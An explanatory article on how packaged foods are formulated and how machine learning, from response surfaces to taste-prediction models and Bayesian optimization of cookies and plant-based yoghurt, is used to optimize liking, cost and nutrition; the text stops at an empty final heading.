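# Machine learning in food product formulation and the objectives it optimizes

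## How packaged foods are designed and where machine learning enters

Food formulation means choosing a product's ingredients, their amounts and the processing steps so that a factory can make the product and a shop can sell it. Reformulation means changing the recipe of a product already on sale, for instance to reduce its salt or cost. Food companies have used statistics for both jobs since the 1970s. More recently they have added machine learning, which fits a mathematical function to past examples and then applies it to new cases. A function trained on old recipes and tasters' scores can estimate how much people will like a recipe that nobody has cooked yet. Other functions, trained on till receipts or clicks, estimate what will sell, where, and to whom.

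Every such system needs a number to raise or lower, such as a taste score, ingredient cost, a nutrition grade or sales. The choice of number matters more as the search gets more thorough. A computer that compares thousands of recipes will improve that number in ways that a cook adjusting one batch at a time would never find, and some of these changes may not benefit the person eating.

### From brief to advertisement

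Most packaged foods begin with a brief that describes the product the company wants, the buyer it has in mind and the price it hopes to charge. Moss (2013), in *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food*, reconstructed one case from the records of Bob Drane, an executive at the American meat company Oscar Mayer. People were buying less red meat in the 1980s, and in 1985 the company ordered Drane to find a new use for its bologna, a sliced sausage. He began by asking mothers about lunch and learned that their most pressing problem was the morning rush. In response, the company created a ready-packed lunch built around sliced meat and named it Lunchables.

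A company can test an idea at this stage without making any food. Moskowitz (2019), in *Commercial Product Design*, describes a study in which 312 people read descriptions of yoghurts, assembled from interchangeable phrases, and put a price on each. Regression, which fits an equation to data, then gave each phrase a dollar value. Machine learning models can also look for unmet demand in material such as reviews, social media and market trends, according to Shalima Sreenath's *How AI Is Reshaping Product Development*, written for the Institute of Food Technologists.

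Developers then make prototypes. Drane's team spread meat, cheese, crackers and wrapping over hotel tables and tried combinations. Bread and fresh carrots would not keep for the two months that the trays had to sit in warehouses and coolers, but crackers would. Natural Cheddar crumbled, so the team moved to processed cheese; a cheaper grade would have saved another two cents a tray but scored worse in taste tests. Machine learning could change prototyping more than any other step, since a model can predict taste, texture and nutrient content from a recipe and a search program can propose recipes to try. *AI for Sustainable Food Futures* (Datta, Buehler and colleagues, 2025) describes computer screening that leaves developers with a handful of prototypes to make instead of hundreds.

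Companies give the prototypes to two kinds of tasters. Trained panelists measure a food's properties by agreeing on words such as "crumbly" and scoring how strongly each one applies. Ordinary consumers rate how much they enjoy the food, usually on a seven- or nine-point scale, and this rating is called the liking score. Heymann (2019), in *A personal history of sensory science*, holds that a sensory scientist has seen nearly every food before it reaches the market, except perhaps fresh fruit and vegetables. A model trained on earlier panels can predict the ranking in advance, and Datta and colleagues report that AI can match an expert food scientist at this. Sreenath still regards human tasting as crucial, so the natural use of the predictions is to choose which samples a panel tastes.

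A recipe that works in a test kitchen may stick to the belts of a production line or cost too much to make there. Lunchables had $218 million in sales in their first twelve months but lost money on every tray until later savings in production made the line profitable. A model can suggest oven temperatures and mixing times for the factory trial, and it can also estimate shelf life. Tac and Kuhl (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation*, list microbial growth, oxidation, moisture movement and texture loss among the changes that models predict from recipe, packaging and storage conditions. Most of these models work for one product and transfer poorly to others.

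Retailers and manufacturers have long forecast demand from past sales and the season. Models now also help them choose a product's price, its place on the shelf or in an app's search results, and who sees its advertisements. Lunchables commercials first addressed mothers, but later ones ran during Saturday-morning cartoons and told children that "lunchtime is all yours".

Sales figures then shape the next recipe. Oscar Mayer added a dessert to the trays, then a chocolate bar or sweets and a sugary drink. It also tried a low-fat version, which tasted worse and sold poorly, and soon dropped it. The company had no machine learning at the time, but its recipes were already being selected for sales.

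### A biscuit as an optimization problem

*Response-surface illustration* (Lenth, 2023), a statistics tutorial with simulated data, varies the flour, butter and sugar in a baking recipe to find the best rating of texture and flavour, while holding the oven temperature and procedure constant. The three ingredients are the design variables, which an optimizer may change. The rating is the objective, which it maximizes. A constraint is a limit that every acceptable recipe must meet. Food safety is the clearest example, and a company might also ban nuts or cap sugar.

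Suppose tasters have scored a few dozen versions of the biscuit on a nine-point scale, and that a statistician has fitted this equation (the numbers are invented):

L = 7.2 − 0.01(s − 24)² − 0.02(b − 20)² + 0.02(s − 24)(b − 20)

Here L is the predicted liking score, s is the percentage of sugar in the dough and b is the percentage of butter, with flour making up the rest. The equation is a forward model, which predicts a property of a food from its recipe. Inverse design starts from the desired property and searches for a recipe that the forward model predicts will have it. With two variables, school calculus is enough to find the maximum, a predicted liking score of 7.2 at 24 percent sugar and 20 percent butter.

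If the company caps sugar at 18 percent and the baker leaves the butter alone, predicted liking falls to 6.84. The last term of the equation links the two ingredients, and in this biscuit less sugar goes better with less butter. Cutting butter to 17 percent raises predicted liking to 7.02, which recovers half the loss. Someone who adjusts one ingredient at a time can easily miss this. The optimizer stops at exactly 18 percent sugar because removing any more would lower the score. To get less sugar than that, the company would have to make low sugar part of the objective.

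The liking score is itself a measurable proxy for what the company cares about, which is sales. "A food product that doesn't taste good will not sell well," the sensory scientist John Hayes explains in IFT's *Penn State Researchers Have a Taste for Sensory Science*. But a high liking score doesn't guarantee high sales, and the best-liked biscuit need not be the one people eat most. Moss describes how US Army researchers, worried that soldiers were throwing away half-eaten rations, asked them which foods they wanted and how often. The soldiers liked turkey tetrazzini, a rich pasta dish, but soon tired of it. White bread never excited them, but they could eat a lot of it without feeling they had had enough.

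### Recipe optimization before machine learning

One of those army researchers was Howard Moskowitz, an experimental psychologist who later became a consultant to Campbell Soup, Kraft and PepsiCo. In an interview for Retro Report's *Bliss Point*, he describes an early experiment in which people tasted about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and rated how sweet each one was and how much they liked it. As the sugar increased, liking rose to a peak, called the "bliss point", and then fell.

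Real foods have many ingredients, so Moskowitz and others used response surface methods, the technique behind the biscuit equation. Developers make a planned set of prototypes, from six or eight up to 45 or more, and consumers taste and rate them. In a typical test, according to Moskowitz, 300 people each taste five to eight samples. Developers then fit an equation to the ratings and use it to predict the best recipe within the range tested, even if nobody has made that recipe. Managers disliked paying for prototypes that were sure to taste bad, but developers need ratings of the bad ones to locate the peak. Researchers also couldn't simply ask people what they wanted, because the products Moskowitz built to match tasters' descriptions of their ideal were not the best liked.

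Averages also hid groups with different tastes. Data on Prego, Campbell's spaghetti sauce, showed that some people liked their sauce plain, some spicy and some extra-chunky. Nobody was selling an extra-chunky sauce at the time, and the one Campbell's introduced was a great success.

The best-documented project is Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper, a soft drink that Moskowitz's firm worked on from 2004. Moss reports 61 formulas, 31 regular and 30 diet, and 3,904 tastings in four American cities. Tasters rated overall liking, strength of taste, quality and how likely they were to buy the drink. The liking curve had the usual upside-down U shape, and its top was flat enough that the maker could use 1.69 millilitres of the sugary flavouring instead of the planned 2 without reducing the drink's appeal. Moskowitz's vice president for research put the saving in the millions. In optimization terms, the company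 was minimizing cost, with liking as a constraint.

The same mathematics can also be used to make food healthier. Milliken, MacLaurin and Setser (1990), in *Using Response Surface Methodology with a Multivariate Response*, used it to develop a muffin that met preset nutritional limits and still had reasonable sensory quality, and Moskowitz worked on a project to cut the sodium in a company's flagship product. People disagree about the effects of its main commercial use. Moss describes a conscious effort to get people "hooked" on cheap, convenient food. Moskowitz told Retro Report that the bliss point just makes food "delicious" and does not make anyone addicted.

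Sreenath calls much of today's AI a rebranding and reinforcement of these older methods, which is fair as a description of the logic. But a response surface covers one product and a few ingredients, and each new product needs a new round of tasting. A machine-learning model can pool past formulas, ingredient chemistry and consumer comments across many products, and it can handle far more variables. The timing was also convenient because, by Moskowitz's account, cost-cutting from the 1990s onward had led companies to replace the large tasting studies with small, cheap comparisons of a few candidates.

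### The Nova groups

Much of the argument about these products turns on the term "ultra-processed food". It comes from Nova, a classification devised at the University of São Paulo that sorts foods by the extent and purpose of their industrial processing. Monteiro, Cannon and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed foods*, define four groups:

- Group 1: unprocessed and minimally processed foods, such as fresh vegetables, chilled meat and pasteurized milk.
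- Group 2: processed culinary ingredients, such as oil, sugar and salt.
- Group 3: processed foods, made by adding group 2 ingredients to group 1 foods, as in canned vegetables, cheese and simple bread.
- Group 4: ultra-processed foods, industrial formulations made largely of substances extracted from foods, usually with additives.

Their practical test for group 4 is whether the ingredient list includes at least one substance that home cooks rarely use, such as maltodextrin or soya protein isolate, or at least one additive that makes the product more appealing, such as a flavouring, colour, sweetener or emulsifier. By this definition, more than half of the calories people eat in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom come from ultra-processed food.

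A sliced wholegrain loaf made from flour, water, salt and yeast belongs to Nova group 3. Adding an emulsifier to keep it soft moves it to group 4, though its fibre and salt content stay the same. Strawberry yoghurt with added flavouring is in group 4 by the ingredient test, but plain yoghurt is harder to classify. Braesco, Souchon and colleagues (2022), in *Ultra-processed foods*, point out that Nova's founding documents list it in group 1 but also treat fermentation as typical of group 3 and milk proteins such as casein as a sign of group 4. Monteiro and colleagues name biscuits among the group 4 foods, yet a packaged shortbread of flour, butter, sugar and salt contains none of the ingredients that would place it there under their test.

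Braesco and colleagues gave 159 French food and nutrition specialists the ingredient lists of 120 products and asked them to assign each product to a Nova group. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 means full agreement, and all the specialists agreed on only three products. The low score makes the confusion look more widespread than it was. For 90 of the products, 91 percent of the answers were group 4, ultra-processed foods, and this kind of statistic drops when nearly everything falls into one category. The specialists disagreed mainly about breads and plain dairy products. The survey also showed that foods in group 4 do not always have poor nutrient content. Of the products that specialists most often put there, 26 percent earned an A on Nutri-Score, a label that grades foods from A to E by their nutrients. Monteiro and colleagues nonetheless call ultra-processed foods "intrinsically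 unhealthy", a claim that needs evidence from feeding trials.

### The data that models learn from

A model can learn only what somebody has recorded, and the records are unevenly shared.

| Kind of data | Example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient composition | FoodData Central, the US government's nutrient database | Public |
| Flavour chemistry | FlavorDB, over 25,000 flavour molecules | Partly public; companies keep much of their own |
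| Recipe collections | Food.com dataset, 522,517 recipes | Public |
| Sensory panels | Company archives of tasters' scores | Mostly proprietary |
| Sales records | Household purchase panels, loyalty cards | Proprietary; some for sale |
| Past formulas and factory settings | Company files | Proprietary |

Some sensory data are open. Tac and Kuhl describe Taste of the Industry, an open set of blind tastings in which more than 2,500 consumers compared plant-based and animal meats across 14 product categories. Researchers can also buy commercial data. *Socio-economic difference in purchases of ultra-processed foods in Australia*, for example, matched commercial records of household shopping to a database of ingredient lists.

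Public recipe collections are a poor substitute for company files. They cover home cooking, so they leave out emulsifiers and extruder settings, and a recipe's popularity on a website is a weak proxy for how much people enjoy the dish. Food labels list ingredients in order of weight but seldom give every amount. A university team can therefore learn cheaply which ingredients go together, but it usually has to run its own tasting or pay for data to find out how well people liked a commercial product or how much of it they bought.

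## Predicting taste and liking from a recipe

Some properties of a food are easy to predict from its recipe. A dough's calories per gram, for example, are the average of its ingredients' calories per gram, weighted by each ingredient's share of the dough's weight. Tac and Kuhl count such nutrient estimates among the earliest uses of AI in food science. Taste is harder to predict because ingredients alter each other's effect and cooking alters all of them. People also use the word "taste" for several different quantities, which causes some confusion about what a model should predict.

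### Intensity, liking, wanting and intake

Taste intensity is how strongly a food tastes of something, such as salt, and liking is how much a person enjoys the food. Wanting is the desire for more of it at a given moment, which can fade within a few mouthfuls and return the next day. Intake is the amount a person eats, in grams or calories, and measuring it requires weighing the food.

Taste intensity, liking and the amount eaten are different measures. A spoonful of lemon juice scores near the top for sourness and near the bottom for liking. Someone might rate a rich chocolate truffle 9 out of 9 for liking but want no more after eating two (30 grams). The same person might rate salted crisps only 6 but finish a 150-gram bag. The army's turkey tetrazzini and white bread differed in much the same way.

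Researchers have built models mainly for intensity and liking, because those are the scores that tasting panels produce.

### A taste model built on weighted averages

In *Predicting food taste with bound-driven optimization*, Tagkopoulos, Sfondilis and colleagues (2026) tried to use a food's ingredient list to calculate how sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami (the savoury taste of glutamate) it is. They started from a Dutch database in which a trained panel had scored 627 foods from 0 to 100 on each taste. They broke 70 of its mixed foods down into ingredients by weight, estimating any amounts missing from the labels, and found taste scores for the ingredients.

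The simplest prediction is a weighted average, in which each ingredient counts according to its share of the weight:

T = v₁T₁ + v₂T₂ + v₃T₃ + …

Here v is an ingredient's share and T its taste score. In an invented example, a tomato soup is 50 percent tomato (saltiness score 4), 49 percent water (0) and 1 percent salt (100). Its predicted saltiness is 0.50 × 4 + 0.49 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 3.

The team then borrowed a refinement from materials science. An engineer who mixes stiff grains into a soft plastic cannot know the stiffness of the result without knowing how the grains lie, but can calculate the lowest and highest values it could have. The formula, published by Hashin and Shtrikman in 1963, is

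A(t) = 1 / [v₁/(T₁ + 2t) + v₂/(T₂ + 2t) + …] − 2t

Setting t to the highest ingredient score gives the upper bound, and setting it to the lowest gives the lower bound. For the soup, the bounds are about 2.7 and almost 0, and the model's prediction is the midpoint, about 1.4. The bounds test whether tastes simply blend, since a blend should fall between them. Using them this way doesn't imply that saltiness is a kind of stiffness.

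Seventy-seven percent of the panel's scores were above the upper bound. For one pea soup, the midpoint for saltiness was 2.8, while the panel's score was 44.

| Taste | Scores above the upper bound | Average error of the midpoint | Average error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salty | 97% | 24.2 | 9.3 |
| Sweet | 93% | 13.0 | 7.6 |
| Umami | 90% | 12.8 | 6.1 |
| Sour | 80% | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Bitter | 26% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

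Tagkopoulos and colleagues attribute the gap to cooking. Boiling off water concentrates salt, sugar and acids. Sugar heated above 160 °C breaks down into new sweet-tasting compounds, and the Maillard reaction, in which amino acids and sugars brown together, adds sweet and savoury ones. Heat also splits protein and frees glutamate, and nucleotides from meat and mushrooms can make glutamate taste up to eight times as strong. A weighted average cannot represent this last effect, because the effect multiplies one ingredient's taste by another's.

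All of these reactions happen, but they are probably not the only reason the method underestimates saltiness. Boiling off half the water in the tomato soup raises its weighted average for saltiness only from 3 to 4, while the foods in the study scored 30 on average. Salt that makes up 1 percent of a soup can add at most 1 point to the weighted average, yet such a soup tastes distinctly salty. Perceived saltiness is not proportional to the weight of the salt, so the method would underestimate it even for a raw salad dressing.

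To correct the predictions, the team added terms calculated from the ingredient list, including the shares of protein, sugar, salt and water, the product of protein and sugar as a stand-in for browning, and the shares of onion-family and fermented ingredients. The team used regression to set each term's weight from 69 of the recipes, predicted the 70th, and repeated this for every recipe. The average error over four tastes fell from 14.7 points to 7.3, and the predictions no longer tended to be too low. The average leaves out bitterness because almost every food scored 3 or less for it, so guessing 2 every time works nearly as well as the model.

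Little of the gain may come from the chemistry. A regression on only the five weighted averages, with no cooking terms, also reached an error of 7.3, so most of the improvement seems to come from scaling up predictions that were too low. For sweetness, the corrected model correlated less closely with the panel (0.70) than the raw midpoint did (0.83). The model also treats fresh mozzarella and aged Gouda as the same ingredient, "cheese", although their free glutamate differs about tenfold.

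An error of this size is acceptable for telling a sweet sauce from a savoury one, but it may be too large for fine adjustments. The typical saltiness error, 9.3 points, is larger than the 5-point cut that the team's optimizer proposed for the pea soup. Some of the error may cancel out between two versions of the same soup, but the team did not have a panel taste the new version. Three of the four authors work for PIPA, a food AI company, or have a financial interest in it, and even they recommend a panel test before production.

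### From flavour and texture to liking

Perfect intensity scores would still leave open whether anyone enjoys the food. Tac and Kuhl (2026), in *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods*, studied this second step with burgers that a chef had made from computer-generated recipes. In a working restaurant in San Francisco, 101 people each tasted six plant-based burgers without knowing what was in them. They rated flavour, texture and overall liking from 1 to 7 and ticked words that described each burger. The fitted equation is

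overall liking = personal baseline + 0.65 × flavour + 0.26 × texture

The baseline accounts for people who rate everything high or low. If someone rates one burger a point higher than another for flavour and the same for texture, the equation predicts an overall score 0.65 points higher. An earlier survey by the same laboratory gave almost the same weights, 0.65 for flavour and 0.28 for texture.

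Two further equations relate flavour and texture scores to the words tasters ticked. Ticking "good aftertaste" went with a flavour score 1.12 points higher, and "off-flavour" with one 1.07 points lower. "Holds together" went with a texture score 1.08 points higher, and "tough" with one 1.33 points lower. Developers can act on results like these. *Open-source benchmarking of plant-based and animal meats* (Van den Bedem, Kuhl and Cotto, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of blind tastings, where people reported off-flavours and odd aftertastes more often for plant-based products than for meat.

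Tac and Kuhl then applied the equations, unchanged, to the earlier survey, which covered six other burgers, four of them containing meat. The predicted average scores were off by 0.125 points for overall liking, 0.200 for flavour and 0.519 for texture. Average liking of the new burgers ranged from 3.1 to 5.3, so the error for overall liking is small. The texture error is large enough to reverse the ranking of two burgers with similar texture scores.

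But the equations rely on ratings that people gave after eating. Someone who enjoyed a burger tends to rate everything about it generously, so the scores for flavour and overall liking rise together whatever the recipe. And a developer with an untried recipe has no flavour rating to enter. Instrument measurements have a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Food Innovation* (2025) reports neural networks that describe how plant-based meats deform under load with R² between 0.92 and 0.99, where R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for and 1 is a perfect fit. But a developer still has to make the product before measuring it, and the measurement doesn't show whether people enjoy chewing it.

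### Belgian beer in 2024

Another approach skips the intermediate ratings and predicts appreciation from chemistry. The best-known attempt is *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning* (Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues, 2024). The team measured 226 chemical properties of 250 commercial Belgian beers in 22 styles. A trained panel of 16 scored the beers on 50 attributes, and the team also collected about 180,000 reviews from the website RateBeer.

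They trained ten kinds of model on 175 of the beers and tested them on the other 75. Ordinary linear regression with interactions between compounds failed badly because it fit the training beers too closely. The best method was gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before. It predicted the reviewers' appreciation with an R² of 0.67 but was close to useless for the trained panel's appreciation, with an R² of 0.09.

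Part of the difference is noise. Beers on RateBeer had hundreds of reviews each on average, enough to cancel out individual quirks that remain in a panel of 16. Reviewers also knew what they were drinking. Their scores correlated much more strongly with price (0.49) than the panel's did (0.19), and the two groups agreed only weakly on which beers were good. Reviewers also marked down whole styles, such as lagers and alcohol-free beers, and a model can infer a beer's style from its chemistry. Some of the model's accuracy on review scores may therefore have come from predicting reputation.

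The most convincing part of the study is the follow-up experiment. The team took a commercial blond beer and added several compounds that the model, trained on reviews, had linked to appreciation, including fruity-smelling ethyl acetate and tart lactic acid. In blind tastings from dark glasses, people significantly preferred the treated beer to the untreated one. They also did so when the team left out the extra alcohol and when it used an alcohol-free beer. However, each comparison involved only 20 or 13 tasters and tested the mixture as a whole, so the results don't show which compounds made the difference.

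Above a certain concentration of a compound, the model's predicted appreciation stayed level however much more was added, even though ethyl acetate, for example, smells of nail polish at high doses. The training set consisted of beers good enough to sell, so it included none with far too much of any compound. Moskowitz's clients resented paying for bad prototypes, and leaving those prototypes out would have created the same gap in their data. An optimizer that relies on such a model needs limits that keep it within the range of the data.

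Later work includes *Machine learning models identify compounds that mimic alcoholic flavor perception in alcohol-free beverages*, which applies the approach to alcohol-free drinks. The same Leuven institutes released its data in 2026. *Volatile and Nonvolatile Contributors to Lager Beer Acceptability in High-Flavor-Liking Consumers* modelled a single group of drinkers and reported an R² of at least 0.95, though on only 18 beers. In *Investigation of aromatic compounds and olfactory profiles in cocoa pulp fermentation*, models predicted overall preference with an accuracy of 0.68, against 0.73 for sourness and 0.74 for savouriness. This gap is smaller than the one in the beer study's panel scores, but it is still consistent with enjoyment being harder to predict than intensity.

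### Ranking products from their labels

Chemical analysis also needs a finished product. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model performs with cheaper information: the ingredient list, the nutrition label, a photograph and a database of the compounds in each ingredient. Only the photograph requires making the food. The savings could be considerable, because an outside consumer test costs between $18,000 and $85,000. Many small companies make do with three to five colleagues as tasters.

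The benchmark covers 215 plant-based meat and dairy products in 24 categories, with more than 21,000 consumer evaluations. The models had to rank the products in each category by how similar tasters had found them to the animal version. Similarity is a reasonable proxy for liking when a company wants to replace an existing product such as sausage, but it is of little use for inventing a new snack.

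One model placed the product that tasters ranked first among its own top three in 67 percent of categories. Random picks would do so in 36 percent, which is high because some categories contain only five products. The model's first choice matched the tasters' in 33 percent of categories, against 12 percent by chance. IFT's *Can AI Predict Deliciousness?* presents the results as a way to narrow the field before a human panel, and they support that use. But they somewhat overstate the approach's accuracy, because the 67 percent, or 16 of 24 categories, was the best result among twelve models and combinations of models. The combination that was most accurate at comparing pairs of products placed the tasters' favorite in its top three in 13 of 24 categories.

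In those two-way comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time, the best combination agreed with the panel's average 68 percent of the time. It combined a statistical model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google that had no training on the tasting data and scored 65 percent alone. The typical human taster also scored 65 percent, so a prediction is about as informative as the opinions of two ordinary tasters. No model could score 100 percent, because the panel's own rankings are unstable. Random halves of the panel agree on only about 82 percent of pairs.

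Thomas and colleagues also estimate what an imperfect ranking is worth to a developer who keeps only the best-looking candidates. Under simple assumptions,

gain = (spread ÷ average) × correlation × selectivity

Spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, and correlation is measured between predicted and true scores. Selectivity is 2.06 for someone who keeps the top 5 percent. For burgers the product is 0.19 × 0.81 × 2.06, so the chosen recipes should score 32 percent above average. Burgers were an unusually good case, though. The average rank correlation over all categories was 0.42, which would roughly halve the gain, to 16 percent. The formula also implies that the selected recipes will taste worse than the model predicts, since some of them reached the top because the model overestimated them.

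The way researchers question a language model also matters. The review *Integrating Cutting-Edge Technologies in Food Sensory and Consumer Science* reports that ChatGPT, acting as a taster of imaginary brownies, described every recipe very favorably. Gemini instead had to choose between two products, and a tendency to praise everything doesn't determine which one a model picks.

### Smell

Much of what people call taste is smell, and models now predict the smells of single molecules well. In 2023 a neural network that reads a molecule as atoms joined by bonds predicted the smells of 400 new molecules, and Thomas and colleagues report that it came closer to a panel's average than the median panelist did. Foods give off mixtures, in which molecules compete for the same receptors in the nose and the balance shifts with concentration. Labelled examples are also scarce. *Decoding Mixture Perception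 through Computational Modeling of Component Interactions* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works around the shortage by first predicting how receptors respond to each molecule, then blending the responses according to concentration and comparing the result with single molecules whose smells are known. On 112 mixtures, its predictions of how alike two mixtures smell had a correlation of 0.93 with human judgements, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for two earlier models. *Molecular Atlas of Key Food Odorants Reveals Mixture‐Level Organization* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a map of food smells to design new aromas. Recognizing a smell is still far from predicting how well a whole food will do. When Thomas and colleagues swapped in three models of molecular taste, with accuracies from 84 to 90 percent, the ranking of foods got neither better nor worse.

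### Who tasted, and how much

All these models reflect the preferences of the people who supplied their training data. The burger study recruited people by email in one city and excluded vegetarians and anyone who ate fewer than four burgers a year. Tasters in two American cities tried the products in TasteBench. RateBeer's reviewers are mostly enthusiasts, and about 70 percent are men. A model trained on these groups' responses may well misjudge what children or older people like, and none of these studies tested for that.

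Averaging hides disagreement even within a panel. In the TasteBench data, agreement between individual tasters was 0.08 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the disagreement is carelessness and some is real difference in taste, but averaging treats both as noise. An optimizer that works from the average could easily miss a product like extra-chunky spaghetti sauce, which only some people prefer. The lager study avoids this by using a separate model for each group of consumers, but each model then has fewer tasters to learn from.

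The portions are also small. The burger kitchen's recipes called for 30 patties of each kind for 101 tasters, so each person got less than a third of a burger, along with portions of five other burgers in the same session. The beer panel tasted between five and twelve beers in a morning. Tasters can notice a bad aftertaste in a few mouthfuls, but they can't tell whether a whole portion becomes cloying or whether people will still enjoy the product in its tenth week. RateBeer's reviewers may have known some beers for years, but a review gives one score and doesn't record how often the reviewer drank the beer.

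None of the datasets behind these models records how much people ate when they could eat freely. The closest measure is a question about intention to buy, asked in the tastings behind TasteBench, but the benchmark's models do not predict the answers. Intake data are probably missing partly because they take more work to collect. In one sitting, 101 people can rate six burgers and produce 606 liking scores. To measure intake, a researcher has to serve each person a full meal of one product and weigh what is left, so the same 101 people produce 101 measurements per meal, and testing all six burgers takes six separate meals.

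## Searching for recipes when goals conflict

A forward model estimates how good a recipe is, but someone still has to decide which recipes to try. For the biscuit with two variables, calculus found the best recipe directly. Real products rarely have a usable equation, and the number of possible recipes grows very fast with the number of ingredients. One burger model has 146 candidate ingredients, which gives about 9 × 10⁴³ possible combinations, even before amounts are considered.

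Researchers choose a search method partly by how much time and money each trial takes. Bayesian optimization suits slow, expensive tastings, while evolutionary search needs thousands of predictions that are quick to compute. Diffusion models generate recipes that resemble existing ones, and researchers then choose among them.

### Choosing the next batch to bake

According to Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), engineers have used Bayesian optimization to design systems since the 1960s, and it is now popular for tuning neural networks. In this method, a model gives every untried recipe a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty, and a rule uses those two numbers to choose which recipe to make next.

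The model is usually a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar recipes get similar scores, and it expresses similarity as a correlation. Suppose that biscuits of a certain kind score 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a baker has tested just one of them, which scored 7. If a new recipe has correlation r with the tested one, and tasters' scores contain no noise, then

predicted score: m = 6 + r × (7 − 6)

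uncertainty: s = √(1 − r²)

A near copy of the tested biscuit (r = 0.99) has a predicted score of 6.99, give or take 0.14, while a less similar recipe (r = 0.5) has one of 6.5, give or take 0.87. With more test results the formulas become matrix equations, but predictions are still more certain for recipes close to those that people have tasted.

A common rule is to pick the recipe with the largest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best score so far, counting any recipe that falls short as zero:

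EI = (m − 7) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), with z = (m − 7) / s

Here φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The near copy has an expected improvement of 0.05 and the less similar recipe 0.15, so the baker should make the less similar one. Its predicted score is lower, but it has a real chance of being much better. The baker then adds the new score to the data and repeats the calculation. To fill a batch of three, the program picks one recipe, then picks the second as if the first were already being baked, and the third as if the first two were.

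### Google's chocolate chip cookies

The method's best-known use in cooking was a demonstration described in *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, a 2017 workshop paper by Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues. Google staff used the company's optimizer, Vizier, to improve a cookie over 144 trials. In Pittsburgh, employees rated 90 recipes against a control cookie. The team took its initial ingredient ranges from recipes on the internet, for example 150 to 500 grams of sugar for 167 grams of flour. When the best cookies seemed to lie near the edge of a range, the team widened it. The team later added orange extract and then cayenne pepper. By the fifth day of baking, the cookies regularly beat the control, a shop-bought brand, so the team started baking its own control.

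The other 54 trials took place at Google's headquarters in California, where bakeries made roughly a thousand cookies per recipe and cafeterias served them as an ordinary lunch dessert. Chefs there could veto or edit a recipe, and Vizier then received the edited version as data. They made most of their edits early, before they trusted the odder suggestions. Diners rated only about 7% of the cookies. The best recipe averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale, between "very good" and "excellent".

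Searching for liking alone led to less sugar in this case. Excluding the sugar in the chocolate, the top-rated cookie had 127 grams in California and 108 grams in Pittsburgh, compared with 315 grams in the original Toll House recipe for the same amount of flour. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because the model fitted to all the Pittsburgh data peaked at 262 grams, which is below the original but more than twice the sugar of the cookie that people there rated highest.

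The evidence that the search worked is also indirect. In California, Vizier's own model predicted that its best cookie would score 1.8 standard deviations above a random recipe from the permitted ranges, but random recipes are easy to beat when some contain a lot of cayenne. Tasters also disagreed about cayenne. Kochanski and colleagues consider the average score a clear limitation because it can hide groups with different tastes, as extra-chunky spaghetti sauce illustrated decades earlier. *The makings of a smart cookie* (Golovin, 2017) describes the team's later work with a Pittsburgh bakery.

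### A plant-based yoghurt

The current version of the method uses a language model. In *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design*, Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues (2026) worked with the company Proxy Foods AI, whose catalogue holds about 88,000 ingredients. That is far too many for Bayesian optimization, which needs more trials as the number of variables grows. So a language-model agent first chose a handful of ingredients and wrote a starting recipe, and the optimizer adjusted only the amounts. For the yoghurt, it varied the amounts of seven ingredients, including coconut cream, water, tapioca starch, lemon juice and salt.

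A trained panel of five scored each yoghurt on four attributes from 0 to 15, and each attribute had a target. The program combined the scores into one number:

utility = 1 − (average distance from target) / 15

| Attribute | Target | Starting recipe | Best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Creaminess | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Tanginess | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Uniformity | 13 | 13 | 12.5 |
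| Utility | 1 | 0.767 | 0.992 |

The team made three recipes in each of ten rounds and found the best one in round seven. However, the table makes the optimizer's contribution look larger than it was. In the first two rounds, the program spread recipes evenly over the permitted amounts, and the first round already reached 0.917. Two-thirds of the gain therefore came before Bayesian optimization proposed any recipes. Thomas and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the agent's choice of ingredients, which seems right.

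The researchers also gave a professional food scientist the same starting recipe and about the same laboratory time, 40 hours. The scientist reached a score of 0.867, missing the target by an average of 2 points per attribute, compared with 0.1 for the optimizer. The comparison was not quite even, because the scientist had never worked on plant-based dairy and chose to make one recipe at a time, completing ten recipes to the optimizer's thirty. Each score came from a single panel session and was noisy, so the best of thirty scores is likely to overstate a recipe's quality more than the best of ten. IFT reports that Soham Patnaik, one of the researchers, wants more trials before generalizing.

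The yoghurt's utility rose from 0.767 to 0.992, which means it moved closer to a written description of yoghurt. The trade press presented this as a gain in taste, and FoodBev Media's *AI-powered research improves sensory performance of plant-based dairy products* gives the improvement as 29 percent. But the panel's protocol excluded liking, and nobody has tested whether people enjoy the yoghurt more. A cottage cheese from the same project improved by 26 percent on this kind of measure, although its dairy flavour rose only from 3 to 5, against a target of 7.

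Salt fell from 1.1 percent of the yoghurt to 0.3 percent. This apparent health benefit was a side effect of the search for the right texture and tang, since the utility included neither saltiness nor sodium. In another product, the salt could just as easily go up. Thomas and colleagues warn that companies could use the method to lower costs or improve palatability while making food less nutritious.

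The team tested whether the language model could do the whole job alone on 24 simulated tasks of matching an animal product's nutrient profile. With noisy scores, as in real tasting, the combined method finished closer to the target than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did by proposing recipes directly (an average distance of 0.48 against 0.68). Without noise, two other language models did about as well as the combined method. The models' first recipes mostly had sensible ingredients in the wrong amounts.

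### Weights, constraints and the Pareto front

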